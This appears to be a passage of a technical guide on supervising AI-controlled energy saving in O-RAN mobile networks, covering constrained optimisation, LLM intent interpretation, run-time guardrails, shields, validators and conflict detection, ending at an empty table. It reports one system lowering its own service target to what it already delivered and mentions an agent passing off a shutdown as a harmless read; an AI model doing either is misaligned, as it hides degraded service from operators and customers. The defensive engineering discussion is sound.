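Suppose the application is about to move phones off cell 37 so that it can put the cell to sleep. It could send the policy in the table, which sets AVOID on cell 37 for users in group 12. The faster controller then steers those phones to other cells but lets a phone stay on cell 37 if it would otherwise risk losing its connection. FORBID allows no such exception, so it puts saving energy ahead of keeping a call.

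The faster controller can report whether it is enforcing a policy and, if not, whether the policy's scope or its statement no longer applies. An "enforced" status does not mean that customers are getting good service.

Some policies contain only a number. The O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC) writes open-source software for these controllers, and its *User Guide and APIs* includes an example policy type with a single field, a whole number called "threshold". According to O-RAN SC's *Overview*, the software checks each new policy's format against its policy type. This check would reject a word in place of the number, but the example sets no unit or permitted range, so 50 and 5,000 would both pass.

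### Limits and permissions

An objective function scores every option, and the system looks for the one with the highest score. Anything the engineers leave out of the formula does not affect the score, so they usually add constraints and permissions.

A constraint forbids certain things and allows the rest, while a permission does the reverse. The difference matters when someone forgets an item. If the engineers leave a capacity cell off the list of cells the application may switch off, the operator loses a little energy saving. If they instead list the cells that must stay on and forget one, a street may lose coverage. A list of permissions is therefore safer for actions that could do serious harm.

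Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, describe a short list of this kind at their company, the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile. Its live energy-saving system may turn off two of a 4G cell's four transmitting antennas. It may also lock a 5G cell to take it out of service, or unlock it to bring it back. Within those limits, the system forecasts traffic and decides what to do with each cell. By the company's own estimate, this saves about 20% of the radio network's energy.

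The operator also has to protect the limits. Clemm and colleagues suggest placing security intents at a deeper level, where they override other intents and regular operations cannot change them. The same arrangement would suit the list of coverage cells.

### Saving energy within a limit

A common way to combine an objective with a limit is to maximise one quantity while keeping another below a set value. Let π be the application's way of choosing, *S* the energy it saves in a night, and *D* the number of connections that drop because of its choices. Both depend on traffic that nobody knows in advance, so engineers use expected values, written *E*. If *b* is the largest acceptable number of dropped connections, the problem is:

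maximise *E*[*S*(π)] subject to *E*[*D*(π)] ≤ *b*

The Lagrangian form turns this into a single score by putting a price on dropped connections:

*L*(π, λ) = *E*[*S*(π)] − λ(*E*[*D*(π)] − *b*), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is that price, here in kilowatt-hours per dropped connection. An algorithm can find λ by repeating two steps. It first looks for the way of choosing that scores highest at the current λ. It then raises λ if more connections were dropped than the limit allows, or lowers it, though never below zero, if fewer were dropped.

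The following illustration has four settings and a limit of six dropped connections a night.

| Setting | Energy saved (kWh) | Dropped connections | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells on | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 72 |
| Cautious | 100 | 2 | 104 | 120 | **148** |
| Medium | 140 | 6 | 140 | **140** | 140 |
| Bold | 160 | 16 | **150** | 110 | 40 |

At a penalty of 1, the bold setting scores best and drops 16 connections, so the penalty rises. At 12, the cautious setting scores best and drops 2, so the penalty falls. At any penalty between 2 and 10, the medium setting scores best, and it saves the most energy within the limit. If the operator allowed 20 dropped connections, the penalty would fall to zero, because even the bold setting would stay within the limit.

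Engineers could instead write a fixed penalty for each dropped connection into the objective function, like the five kilowatt-hours in the first table. They would then have to accept however many dropped connections resulted, which would vary with traffic. When they set a limit on dropped connections, the algorithm finds the penalty needed to meet it. Most people find it easier to say how many dropped connections they would tolerate than how much electricity each one is worth.

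This limit is still not a hard constraint, because the algorithm may exceed it while searching for the right penalty. A limit on the expected value also allows very bad nights. For example, 29 nights without a dropped connection and one night with 180 average six per night. For limits that must never be exceeded, engineers can remove the dangerous option or have software test every proposed action before it takes effect.

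### What an average hides

Averages over cells cause the same problem as averages over nights. Suppose each of the town's 100 cells handles 1,000 connections a night, and the operator allows up to 0.1% of connections across the network to drop. The application switches off several capacity cells around coverage cell 8, which becomes overloaded and drops 100 of its 1,000 connections. The other 99 cells drop none. The network has dropped 100 of its 100,000 connections, or 0.1%, so the application has met its limit even though one customer in ten around cell 8 lost a connection.

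The engineers can rewrite the limit so that it applies to each cell *i*:

*E*[*D*ᵢ(π)] ≤ *b*ᵢ for every cell *i* from 1 to 100

Each cell may now drop one connection a night, and cell 8 has dropped 100. The Lagrangian has changed too, because each cell has its own price:

*L* = *E*[*S*(π)] − Σᵢ λᵢ(*E*[*D*ᵢ(π)] − *b*ᵢ)

The penalty for cell 8 rises until the application keeps enough capacity switched on nearby. In parts of town where no connections drop, the penalty stays at zero and the application keeps saving energy. Tightening the network-wide limit would have worked less well because it would have raised the penalty everywhere, including in those areas.

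Setting a limit for each cell can reduce the total saving but never increase it, because any plan that meets all 100 cell limits also meets the network-wide limit. Limits for single cells are also harder to measure. Suppose a healthy cell handles 1,000 connections a night and drops one in 2,000 on average, which is half the permitted rate. If drops occur independently, it will drop two or more on about 9% of nights. If all 100 cells were like this, about nine would break the limit by chance on an average night. Counting over a week and allowing seven drops cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but a cell could then have all seven drops in one bad hour without breaking the limit.

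A limit for each cell can also miss problems caused by putting a cell to sleep, because a sleeping cell handles no connections and so cannot break its own limit. Its former users are counted on neighbouring cells, or not at all if they have lost their signal. Rakuten Mobile has a similar problem because locked 5G cells may send no performance data, in which case its system relies on measurements from the 4G cells underneath. The limit should therefore cover the area a cell serves, whether or not the cell is on.

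### From an intent to a radio setting

Someone has to turn "as usual" into a measure, a number and a choice between an average and a limit for each cell. In *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks*, Demirel, Wang and Soldati (2026), researchers at the equipment vendor Ericsson, propose giving this work to a language model. They divide the steps from intent to action among three agents called the interpreter, the optimiser and the controller.

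The interpreter, which is the language model, converts the request into a template with an objective and a list of constraints. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026), an earlier and longer account of the design, lists the template's fields. The fields for each constraint include the measure, the threshold, the scope (such as each user or each cell) and the aggregation, which may be a mean, a minimum or a percentile.

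The optimiser turns the template into a problem with a quantity to minimise or maximise and limits to respect. It adjusts weights that determine how the controller balances competing aims, rather than setting the radio equipment directly. Because no known formula links these weights to the network's performance, the optimiser tries some values, measures the result, updates a statistical model and uses the model to choose the next values.

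The controller makes the fast decisions. In Ericsson's test, it performed link adaptation, which means choosing how much data to pack into each transmission. Packing in more can raise the data rate but makes errors more likely. The controller acted about every millisecond, the optimiser every half-second to a second, and the interpreter over several seconds. After the first translation, the interpreter acted only when the network persistently missed a requirement.

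One test intent was to maximise the cell's data rate while guaranteeing 99.99% reliability for critical traffic and serving ordinary mobile broadband as well as possible. The optimiser used the resulting template to set a weight near 0 for critical traffic, which made the controller cautious, and about 0.45 for broadband, which made it less cautious. Demirel and colleagues compared this approach with standard 5G link adaptation and with models trained using rewards (reinforcement learning). The table gives results from 100 simulated runs.

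| Method | Critical traffic: transmissions failing at first attempt, median | Same, 90th percentile | Streaming: data rate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's three agents | 0.39% | 1.79% | 23.2 Mbps |
| Learned model tuned for data rate | 12.86% | 17.26% | 23.0 Mbps |
| Learned model tuned for reliability | 6.29% | 9.08% | 21.8 Mbps |
| Standard 5G, aiming for 1% failures | 0.91% | 2.82% | 13.4 Mbps |
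| Standard 5G, aiming for 10% failures | 9.36% | 11.10% | 19.4 Mbps |

The other methods need a separate configuration for each service, so a fair comparison uses the best configuration for each. On that basis, the three agents had less than half the median failure rate of standard 5G for critical traffic, and their streaming rate was about 20% higher. Their streaming rate was only about 1% higher than that of the learned model tuned for data rate.

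These results are stronger evidence for the optimiser and the controller than for the language model. The template did not change in the two-minute run that Demirel and colleagues show for this intent, so an engineer who wrote the same template by hand could have expected the same performance. The earlier paper also reports a two-minute simulation of the "guarantee", in which reliability exceeded the 99.99% target for 94% of the time and was at or below it for about seven seconds.

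### Judgements that move to the interpreter

In a second test, the intent was to maximise the cell's data rate and give streaming users an average of at least 7 megabits a second "when possible". Some users' signals were too weak for this. When the optimiser reported that the network kept missing the requirement, the interpreter lowered it, to 4.25 megabits a second in the example shown. The cell's total data rate was 7.0% higher than with a version that kept the requirement fixed.

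An engineer might have made the same choice, but it was not purely technical. The earlier paper explains that lowering the requirement frees radio capacity from users with poor signals for users with better ones. The interpreter took "when possible" to mean this.

The interpreter therefore makes several judgements that the engineer used to make. It decides which measure represents a word such as "reliable", whose service the limit protects, whether an average is good enough, when a requirement has become unrealistic, and which network function should handle the request. This gives the interpreter revision authority, as defined earlier, over part of the policy.

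People can limit that authority. In the earlier design, the language model may only recommend raising the threshold, lowering it or leaving it alone. Conventional code then calculates the size of the change, subject to a floor, a ceiling, a maximum number of changes and a waiting period between them. The later paper adds that an intent can specify which requirements the interpreter may relax and by how much. For example, an engineer could set a minimum of 6 megabits instead of leaving "when possible" undefined.

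### When the interpreter gets it wrong

Demirel and colleagues tested their newer interpreter on 1,000 synthetic intents. Every template had the correct format, but 80 (8.0%) had the wrong meaning. In the earlier study, they trained a smaller model on 90,000 pairs of intents and templates, which raised the number of fully correct templates from 113 to 980 out of 1,000. The figure of 113 somewhat exaggerates how often the untrained model misread intents, because the grading was strict and the model often chose plausible measures that differed from the expected ones.

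The next table lists the main errors in the constraints. One template could contain several of them. The last column illustrates how each error might appear in the cell-switching application.

| Error | Before training | After training | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | 724 | 4 | Large savings and no alarm, because nothing checks the forgotten limit |
| Extra constraint | 737 | 5 | Smaller savings than expected |
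| Wrong scope | 76 | 10 | Good figures for the network and complaints from one street |
| Wrong threshold | 60 | 2 | Service a little too poor, or savings a little too small, every night |
| Wrong comparison sign | 68 | 2 | Absurd behaviour on the first night, if "at least" has become "at most" |
| Wrong aggregation | 20 | 2 | A good average and very slow data for a few users |

After training, wrong scope was the most common error, occurring in half of the 20 faulty templates. The scope field specifies whether a limit applies to the whole network or to each cell, the same distinction that hid the problem at cell 8.

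A format check would not have caught these errors, because all 887 faulty templates from the untrained model were valid in format, as were the 80 from the newer interpreter. The 92% and 98% success rates are not directly comparable, since the studies used different models and described correctness differently. Both studies come from Ericsson and used synthetic intents. Engineers' real requests, with local place names and unstated assumptions, could well be harder.

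Even a 2% error rate matters, because one misread intent can affect all 1,440 choices that night. Clemm and colleagues warn that more automation, combined with vague intents, can amplify errors in this way. They recommend that the system refine an intent with the user, asking about anything it cannot work out and having the user confirm the result. In the running example, the engineer would see "at least 5 megabits a second for 95% of users in every cell" and could correct it before the first cell was switched off. Asking for confirmation is practical because people write intents far less often than the application switches cells.

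### When the instructions themselves are wrong

A system can also translate an instruction perfectly and still do harm because the instruction was incomplete. Suppose the engineers limit dropped connections but forget to set a minimum data speed. The application can then crowd everyone onto the coverage cells, where calls stay connected but web pages barely load. Its reports will show high savings and few dropped connections. The first sign of trouble will probably be complaints or a measurement that someone collects for another reason.

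Choosing the wrong measure is harder to spot, because a limit exists and the system meets it. Dropped connections are a proxy (a stand-in measurement) for poor service, but they only include phones that had already connected. If the remaining cells are so full that they refuse new calls, the refused calls are not included, and the dropped-connection figure may even improve. An engineer can check for this by comparing the proxy with something the application is not trying to improve, such as call attempts. If dropped connections fall while failed attempts rise, the proxy no longer reflects the quality of service.

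If a system can change its own target and reports compare performance only with the latest one, service can also get steadily worse while the network appears to comply. In a worked example in Ericsson's earlier paper, the required rate was 7 megabits a second. The measured rate averaged 6.92 over the monitoring period, fell as low as 3.08 and was below the requirement 60% of the time. The system lowered the requirement to 6.92, the average it was already delivering. Clemm and colleagues call a gradual departure from what the user wanted "intent drift" and propose detecting it by comparing the network's state with the intents users have validated. Ericsson's template helps because it logs the old and new thresholds, but the operator still has to measure against the original 7 megabits a second.

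Instructions can also conflict, as when saving energy would break a guarantee to a business customer. If separate applications handle the two aims, they may switch a cell off and on every 15 minutes, which is easy to see in the logs. The conflict is no longer visible when a single optimiser adds both aims into one score. The choice of units can then set the priority by accident, because recording energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours makes it count a thousand times more.

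The survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* treats resolving such conflicts as a separate stage, after translating the intents and before putting them into effect. Ericsson's later paper gives a partial rule that goals such as saving energy must not compromise the service promised to users. This rule would keep cell 37 on for the business customer, but it would not help when there isn't enough capacity to meet two customers' guarantees. The operator therefore also needs to write down whose guarantee to relax first, and by how much.

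## Checking each action before it takes effect

A written limit protects customers only if something enforces it when the system acts. A learned model can exceed a limit that engineers trained it to respect, and a language model can misread one. Operators can therefore add run-time checks, which a proposed action must pass before it reaches the live network.

### Separating the proposal from the command

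With a run-time check, the energy application sends a proposal, such as "switch off cell 37 from 02:15 to 02:30", to a second program instead of switching cells itself. The second program decides whether to send the command, and only it holds the credentials for the radio equipment. If the application also held them, a fault in it could bypass the check.

Belter and Głąbowski trace this arrangement to the Simplex architecture from safety-critical control. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the advanced one starts to behave unsafely. Engineers then have to verify the simpler controller and the switching rule, but they don't have to predict everything a neural network might do. For the sixty capacity cells, the simpler controller could keep every cell on, which wastes electricity but needs no learned model.

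Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, the checking program can weaken it, for example by lowering cell 37's power instead of switching it off. It can also postpone the action, or undo it later if conditions change.

A check adds little if it relies on the proposer's own description of the action. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a checking layer that looks up each action in the network's own data model, so a faulty or malicious agent can't pass off a shutdown as a harmless data read. The same applies to measurements. If the application and the checker both read cell 37's load from the same broken counter, they will make the same mistake.

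Some checks have to wait until just before a command is sent, such as confirming that all users have left a cell before it is switched off. In *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024), the energy application uses an A1 policy to inform a traffic-steering application which cell is to be switched off. The traffic-steering application moves the users, and the energy application switches the cell off after receiving a message that it is empty.

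### Fixed bounds

The simplest check compares a proposal with limits that engineers set beforehand. Sharma's examples are a transmit power between 0 and 46 dBm, at most five changes a minute to the policy for moving phones between cells, and a minimum number of active cells in each area. Such checks need little computing, are easy for engineers to read, and work the same way whether a neural network or a person made the proposal.

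Checking each action separately can still let a harmful combination through. Suppose a capacity cell may be switched off only if a neighbouring capacity cell is on. Cells 37 and 41 are neighbours, and the application proposes switching off both at 02:15. If the checker tests both proposals against the network as it was at 02:14, each passes because the other cell is on, and both cells are switched off. The checker should test the second proposal against the network as the first will leave it.

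The equipment may also fail to enforce a limit that the checker has approved. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a small 5G network with a software-defined radio and five phones. One application set the maximum share of radio capacity for each of three slices, which are portions of the network reserved for particular services or customers. Slices exceeded their maximum in 13% of measurements during a short run and 39% during a longer, busier one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that their base-station software treated the maximum as a weighting rather than a ceiling. The percentages are approximate because they estimated each slice's share from its traffic, but an operator should still test whether its equipment enforces a limit before relying on it.

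### Shields for learning systems

A shield keeps a learning system from taking unsafe actions, either by offering it only safe options or by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning because the model learns partly by trial and error, and errors on a live network affect customers. *Hybrid AI for AI-Native RAN Control*, a survey by Aroua, Arouk and Alizadeh (2026), notes that reinforcement learning may struggle with hard constraints and typically gives limited guarantees of safety.

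Another survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), distinguishes limits on a total over time from limits on each step. The Lagrangian method described earlier suits limits on a total because it adjusts a penalty until the expected total is acceptable. A shield enforces per-step limits by testing each choice.

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) tested both approaches in a simulated network. One base station divided its capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming, with gaming traffic taken from recordings of real games. Ten times a second, a learned model chose how much capacity each service would get. It was trained to use as little capacity as possible while keeping delays short. The limit on average delay for gaming data was 10 milliseconds during training. The tests used either the same limit or a stricter one of 5 milliseconds, with familiar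 or unfamiliar traffic.

The shield uses a second model, trained on earlier data, to predict the delay that each proposed division of capacity would cause. If the prediction exceeds a limit, the shield finds the divisions predicted to meet every limit and picks the one closest to the proposal:

minimise ½‖*a*′ − *a*‖² subject to *Ĉ*ᵢ(*a*′) ≤ *ω*ᵢ for every service *i*

Here *a* is the proposed division, *a*′ its replacement, *Ĉ*ᵢ the predicted delay for service *i* and *ω*ᵢ the limit on that delay. Picking the closest safe division keeps as much as possible of the first model's capacity savings.

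Nagib and colleagues compared the shielded system with one that used the same learning method and reward but no shield, and with another that used a Lagrangian method. All three trained in advance and kept learning during 10,000 test steps.

The shielded system broke the limit on individual steps up to 93% less often than the comparison systems, with up to 83% lower average delay and up to 22% less capacity used. These are the largest differences found, so they don't describe a typical case. The unshielded system used the least capacity but exceeded the long-term delay limit in all four types of test. The Lagrangian system kept to the limit on individual steps only when conditions resembled those in training. This is a serious weakness on a network where traffic changes, because the system's penalty for delay may be based on conditions that no longer hold.

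The shield can also make mistakes because it relies on a learned prediction. Its typical error (root-mean-square) was about 4.4 milliseconds, for delays between 0 and 50 milliseconds. With a 5-millisecond limit, a division predicted to cause a 4-millisecond delay could easily cause an 8-millisecond one. The shield performed worse under the stricter limit, and Nagib and colleagues suggest prediction error as a possible reason. They report that a perfect predictor gave very similar results overall, but don't show the data. Their published procedure also has no step for when no division meets every limit, as may happen when a base station is overloaded, so an operator would need to add a fallback.

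A check can allow for prediction errors by including a safety margin based on past errors. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, use such a margin when checking signal strength. They compared 180 predictions with the outcomes and calculated a margin of 3.36 decibels, intended to cover 95% of future errors. If the signal must stay at or above −95 dBm, their check accepts a change only when the predicted signal is at least −91.64 dBm. It intervenes when the prediction is below −98.36 dBm, because even a favourable error of 3.36 decibels would leave the signal too weak. Between those two values, it holds back any power reduction and waits for up to two half-second cycles before intervening.

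The margin covered 94.7% of errors in separate tests, close to the target. That coverage holds only while future errors resemble past ones, so a margin measured on ordinary nights may be too small for the festival.

A margin can't make up for a poor predictor. If the prediction errors in Nagib and colleagues' shield followed a bell curve with the same spread at every delay, the margin would have to be about 7.3 milliseconds to cover 95% of dangerous underestimates. That exceeds the 5-millisecond limit, so the shield would reject every division.

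### Independent review

Bounds and shields test for dangers that engineers have anticipated. A reviewer with its own information may detect other dangers, such as roadworks that have just cut off a neighbouring site. Sharma calls such a reviewer a validator. It may be another learned model, a set of rules or a program that looks up the state of the network. It returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain", and must give a reason when it disagrees.

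Validators must differ from one another in model architecture, training data or method. The proposing agent can't review its own proposal, and only the operator can appoint validators.

These rules do not guarantee that validators make different mistakes. Suppose each of three validators misses one harmful proposal in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss only one in 1,000. If they all rely on the same faulty coverage map, they can consistently miss the same harmful proposals, even if one is a neural network and another a list of rules. It is therefore more important for validators to use separate sources of information than different software.

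Requiring every validator to agree also blocks more harmless proposals. If each of three validators wrongly objects to one harmless proposal in ten, again independently, this rule blocks about 27% of them. Requiring only two of the three to agree blocks about 3%, but it lets through 28 harmful proposals in 1,000 instead of one. For cell switching, wrongly blocking a proposal wastes only a little electricity, so the operator can accept the stricter rule.

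### Scoring a proposal to choose the check

Reviewing every small change with three validators would be slow and expensive. Sharma, who works at Ericsson, suggests scoring each proposal on six dimensions and using the weighted sum of the scores to decide how thoroughly to check it.

| Dimension | Scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One network element 1, several 2, a slice 3, the whole network 4 | 1 |
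| Type of action | Read 0, configure 1, activate 2, deactivate 3, shut down 4 | 1 |
| Service affected | Sensors and machines 1, ordinary mobile data 2, critical low-delay traffic 3, emergency service 4 | 1.5 |
| Proposer's mode | Advisory 0, supervised 1, autonomous 2 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Immediate 0, delayed 1, irreversible 2 | 1 |
| Recent pattern | Normal 0, frequent changes 1, reversals or a burst from several agents 2 | 1.5 |

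The highest possible total is 21. With a total of 4 or less, the action goes ahead and the system logs it. From 5 to 8, the action has to pass a bounds check. From 9 to 12, one validator has to agree. At 13 or above, two of three validators normally have to agree, but all three must agree if the action affects emergency service.

The first row below is Sharma's own example. The others apply the same scores to variations on it and to the running example.

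| Proposal | Scope | Action | Service | Mode | Reversibility | Pattern | Total | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off an emergency cell, autonomous mode | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | Three validators, unanimous |
| The same, supervised mode | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | One validator |
| The same, autonomous mode, in a network without slices | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | One validator |
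| Switch off an ordinary capacity cell, autonomous mode | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | One validator |
| The same capacity cell, just after switching it on | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 | Three validators, two agree |
| Change the switch-off threshold for all sixty cells, autonomous mode | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Bounds check |

In Sharma's example, the cell has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in its area. One validator approves switching it off because its load is zero. The other two object because no other cell covers the area, so the system blocks the action.

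In supervised mode, the score falls to 12 and a single validator decides. If that were the validator that looked only at load, the cell would be switched off. A lower score might be reasonable if an engineer had approved the action, but the score depends on the application's general mode, not on whether anyone has reviewed this proposal.

The third row has a similar weakness. In a network without slices, the scheme treats every cell as carrying ordinary mobile data, so the emergency cell gets the same score as any capacity cell, although customers depend on it as much as they would in a network with slices.

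Adding up points also produces some odd rankings. Switching an ordinary cell off again soon after switching it on scores 13, the same as cutting off an area's emergency service. A new threshold for all sixty cells could cause problems every night, but it gets a lighter check than switching off one of those cells for 15 minutes. Under the earlier ratings, a person had to approve the threshold change.

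An operator could instead set a hard constraint against switching off the last cell that provides emergency coverage to an area. This gives the same result in autonomous and supervised mode, and a low score on another dimension can't cancel it out. However, it needs an accurate record of which cells cover which areas, and it addresses only the loss of emergency coverage.

The two methods work well together if the operator applies hard constraints first and then uses scores to decide how closely to examine the remaining actions. Sharma's scheme allows such constraints, either in the bounds check or as one of the validators. But a validator's objection is only one vote unless the scheme detects that emergency service is at stake. At scores below 13, the scheme might consult a different validator and never apply the rule. The constraint should therefore be a veto that applies at every score.

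### When a limit or a validator is missing

The scheme's defaults matter because few operators will have defined every limit on the first day. If a parameter has no bounds, Sharma's bounds check records a pass and adds a note to the log. A proposal that scores between 9 and 12 should get an independent review, but if the operator has too few sufficiently different validators, the scheme uses the bounds check instead. If the bounds are also missing, the proposal could therefore go ahead with no effective check.

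Another passage conflicts with that instruction by requiring the system to escalate proposals scoring 9 or more to the operator's staff when no validators are available. For proposals scoring 13 or more, the scheme both blocks and escalates the proposal if no validators answer. If some answer but too few for the required majority, it accepts a single validator's decision.

When the validator is missing, the better default for a request to switch off a cell is to escalate or refuse it, since the cell stays on. Refusing a repair by default could do more harm, because the outage would continue while the system waited for the validator. The operator should therefore choose the default separately for each type of action.

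Sharma states that the scheme has not been evaluated empirically, so nobody has shown how many harmful actions it would stop or how many useful ones it would delay. Small changes to the weights can also move a proposal from one level of checking to another. Sharma recommends first running the scheme so that it only logs its decisions, which lets the operator adjust the thresholds before the scheme blocks anything.

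### When two acceptable actions conflict

A proposal can pass all these checks and still cause harm because another control loop is changing the same part of the network. Researchers on O-RAN distinguish three types of conflict:

- In a direct conflict, two applications change the same setting, as when one raises a cell's power and the other lowers it.
- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same aspect of the network.
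- In an implicit conflict, an application has a side effect that nobody had listed, so the link appears only during operation.

In *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) simulated an indirect conflict between a load-balancing application and a mobility application. The load balancer adjusts an offset that makes phones more or less likely to choose a cell. The mobility application sets how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal must be, and for how long, before a phone moves to that cell. It is meant to prevent unnecessary moves, especially back and forth between two cells.

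Suppose the load balancer pushes phones out of a busy cell and some of them return. The mobility application responds by making phones wait longer before they move. The cell then stays busy, and the load balancer pushes harder. Both applications are working as designed, and every setting stays within its bounds.

Adamczyk and Kliks detect such conflicts by grouping related settings in advance. If an application tries to change a setting while another application's change to a related one is still in effect, the system treats this as a conflict. It accepts changes from the application with priority and rejects changes from the other, which must wait before trying again. The table compares three 200-second simulations.

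| Result | No conflict handling | Load balancer has priority | Mobility application has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction with data rate | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost radio connections | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Moves between cells | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Moves back and forth | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

Giving the mobility application priority improved most results. Giving the load balancer priority reduced blocked calls by 7% but caused more dropped connections. Detecting the conflict does not show which result matters more to the operator. The differences are also small for results from single simulations. In *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), a related study by the same researchers, giving the mobility application priority cut moves between cells by over 7% but stopped the load balancer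 from relieving busy cells.

The 2026 study by Wadud and colleagues is closer to the running example. In a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 phones, one application requested more transmit power to improve coverage while another requested less to save energy. Wadud and colleagues compared their check, which used a 3.36-decibel margin, against two alternatives, always giving coverage priority and allowing every request. They repeated the test under 20 sets of random conditions that they had not used to set the margin.

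| Policy | Data rate | Energy used by the radios | Signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every request through | 68.4 Mbps | 4,513 J | 92.8% |
| Always give coverage priority | 76.8 Mbps | 4,426 J | 78.5% |
| Check with a margin | 80.2 Mbps | 4,396 J | 58.2% |

The check performed best on all three measures, but the signal was still below the minimum at more than half of the decisions. In 30 cases, even blocking every power reduction could not restore it, because a run-time check can only prevent actions that worsen coverage, not add coverage that the network lacks. The energy figures are hard to interpret, because energy use also fell when coverage always took priority over energy saving.

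Wadud and colleagues report that their check intervened 30% less often than the fixed priority. In the run they break down, the fixed priority overrode all 400 conflicting requests. The check overrode 280, but it also delayed 101 and left only 19 unchanged. The signal never fell below the minimum after an accepted request, which is encouraging but covers few cases.

Intervening every time may still be wasteful. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes an earlier simulation by the same group, with four applications. The system deferred about 67% of conflicts, intervened in 20% and tolerated 13%. Its average net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening, though this ratio depends on the costs and benefits the researchers assigned.

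### How well systems detect conflicts

Detection can be fast when engineers know which settings affect which results. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) report in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* that a set of rules identified the type of conflict in 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds with 100% accuracy. They tested the rules on a model of five invented applications. Detection started only after a performance measure had crossed its threshold, so the rules could help explain a problem but not prevent it.

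Sinha and colleagues tested the detector on their five-phone network. One application set each slice's share of the cell's capacity, while another guaranteed 40% of that capacity to one phone in each of three slices. The cell could meet any one of these guarantees, but together they added up to 120% of its capacity, and each exceeded its slice's usual share of about a third. In 17 minutes, the detector recorded 147 guarantees above a slice's maximum and 49 cases where the combined guarantees exceeded the cell's capacity.

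The detector recognised contradictions on real equipment, but these numbers do not measure how often contradictions arise in normal operation. Sinha and colleagues created them deliberately, and each activation produced three of the first type and one of the second. They did not measure whether users' service suffered. The detector also recorded 11 cases of a slice's share changing repeatedly, which ordinary changes in traffic could explain.

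Hidden links are harder to find. *QACM* (2024) uses the settings of four common applications to list their direct and indirect conflicts, but says that establishing implicit conflicts requires simulating the live network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes several attempts to find such links, including running applications in an isolated test environment and training models on maps of their known connections. According to *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), methods that look for conflicts before deployment cannot confirm whether the resulting loss of performance is tolerable.

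Sharma's scheme detects only direct conflicts, such as one application trying to switch cell 37 on while another tries to switch it off. It would miss the conflict between the load balancer and the mobility application.

An approval can also go out of date before the system acts on it. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, an energy controller gets approval to switch off one of a network's carriers, the radio channels on which it transmits. Another controller then predicts a rise in traffic that will need that carrier's capacity. The approval was correct when the checker gave it, but one of its assumptions no longer holds. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision with its assumptions and checking them again before the system carries it out. In the running example, the approval for cell 37 could depend on its neighbours staying on and their load staying below a limit. If either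 condition stopped holding, the checker would have to review the proposal again. Belter and Głąbowski have not tested their design experimentally.

### What the fast controller has no time to check

The energy application decides every 15 minutes, which leaves time for all these checks. Applications in the faster controller have between about 10 milliseconds and a second for the whole loop. Belter and Głąbowski express the limit as:

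*T*(decision) + *T*(check) + *T*(enforcement) ≤ *T*(loop)

If a loop takes 100 milliseconds, with 60 spent on the decision and 25 on sending and applying the command, at most 15 milliseconds are left for the check. Sharma therefore proposes a reduced version of the scheme for the faster controller.

| Check | Slower controller | Faster controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | Before the action | Before the action, using limits stored locally |
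| One or more independent validators | Before the action | Only after escalation to the slower controller |
| Direct conflicts with other applications | Before the action | Only after escalation |
| Repeated changes and reversals | Before the action | After the action |

Escalating an action to the slower controller can take longer than the time available to act. The designer of a 100-millisecond loop therefore has to specify what happens in the meantime, such as keeping the previous setting. Checking for reversals afterwards also allows some harm, because an application that reversed a setting every 100 milliseconds could do so ten times before an alert arrived one second later.

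Checking for conflicts takes longer as the number of applications grows. Twenty applications form 190 pairs, and the faster controller can't analyse every pair before each action. Belter and Głąbowski suggest examining only applications that share resources with the one proposing the action. Deeper analysis can run alongside the loop and inform later decisions, but it can't stop the current one.

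A simple prediction may still be fast enough to check each action. The check by Wadud and colleagues adds the requested power changes to the current signal strength and compares the result with a minimum and a stored margin. It ran in a simulated half-second loop. This arithmetic is much faster than simulating the whole network or using three validators, but it covers only the one effect engineers chose to predict.

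For the fastest decisions, the slower controller can do much of the checking in advance and send down a list of safe settings, like the limits it set for the antenna array. Settings on the list may become unsafe if traffic changes or a neighbouring cell fails, so the list needs an expiry time and a safe setting to use once it expires. Aroua and colleagues found that few of the fast applications they reviewed had an explicit step for turning a model's output into a decision the network could safely carry out.

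## Testing the system and releasing it in stages

Run-time checks can also have faults, so the operator must test the energy application and its checks together before the application controls real cells, starting where mistakes do no harm. The table gives six stages for the running example. The results in the last column are illustrative, and the operator should set its own before each stage starts, when nobody yet has a reason to accept weaker ones.

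| Stage | What happens to the application's choices | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
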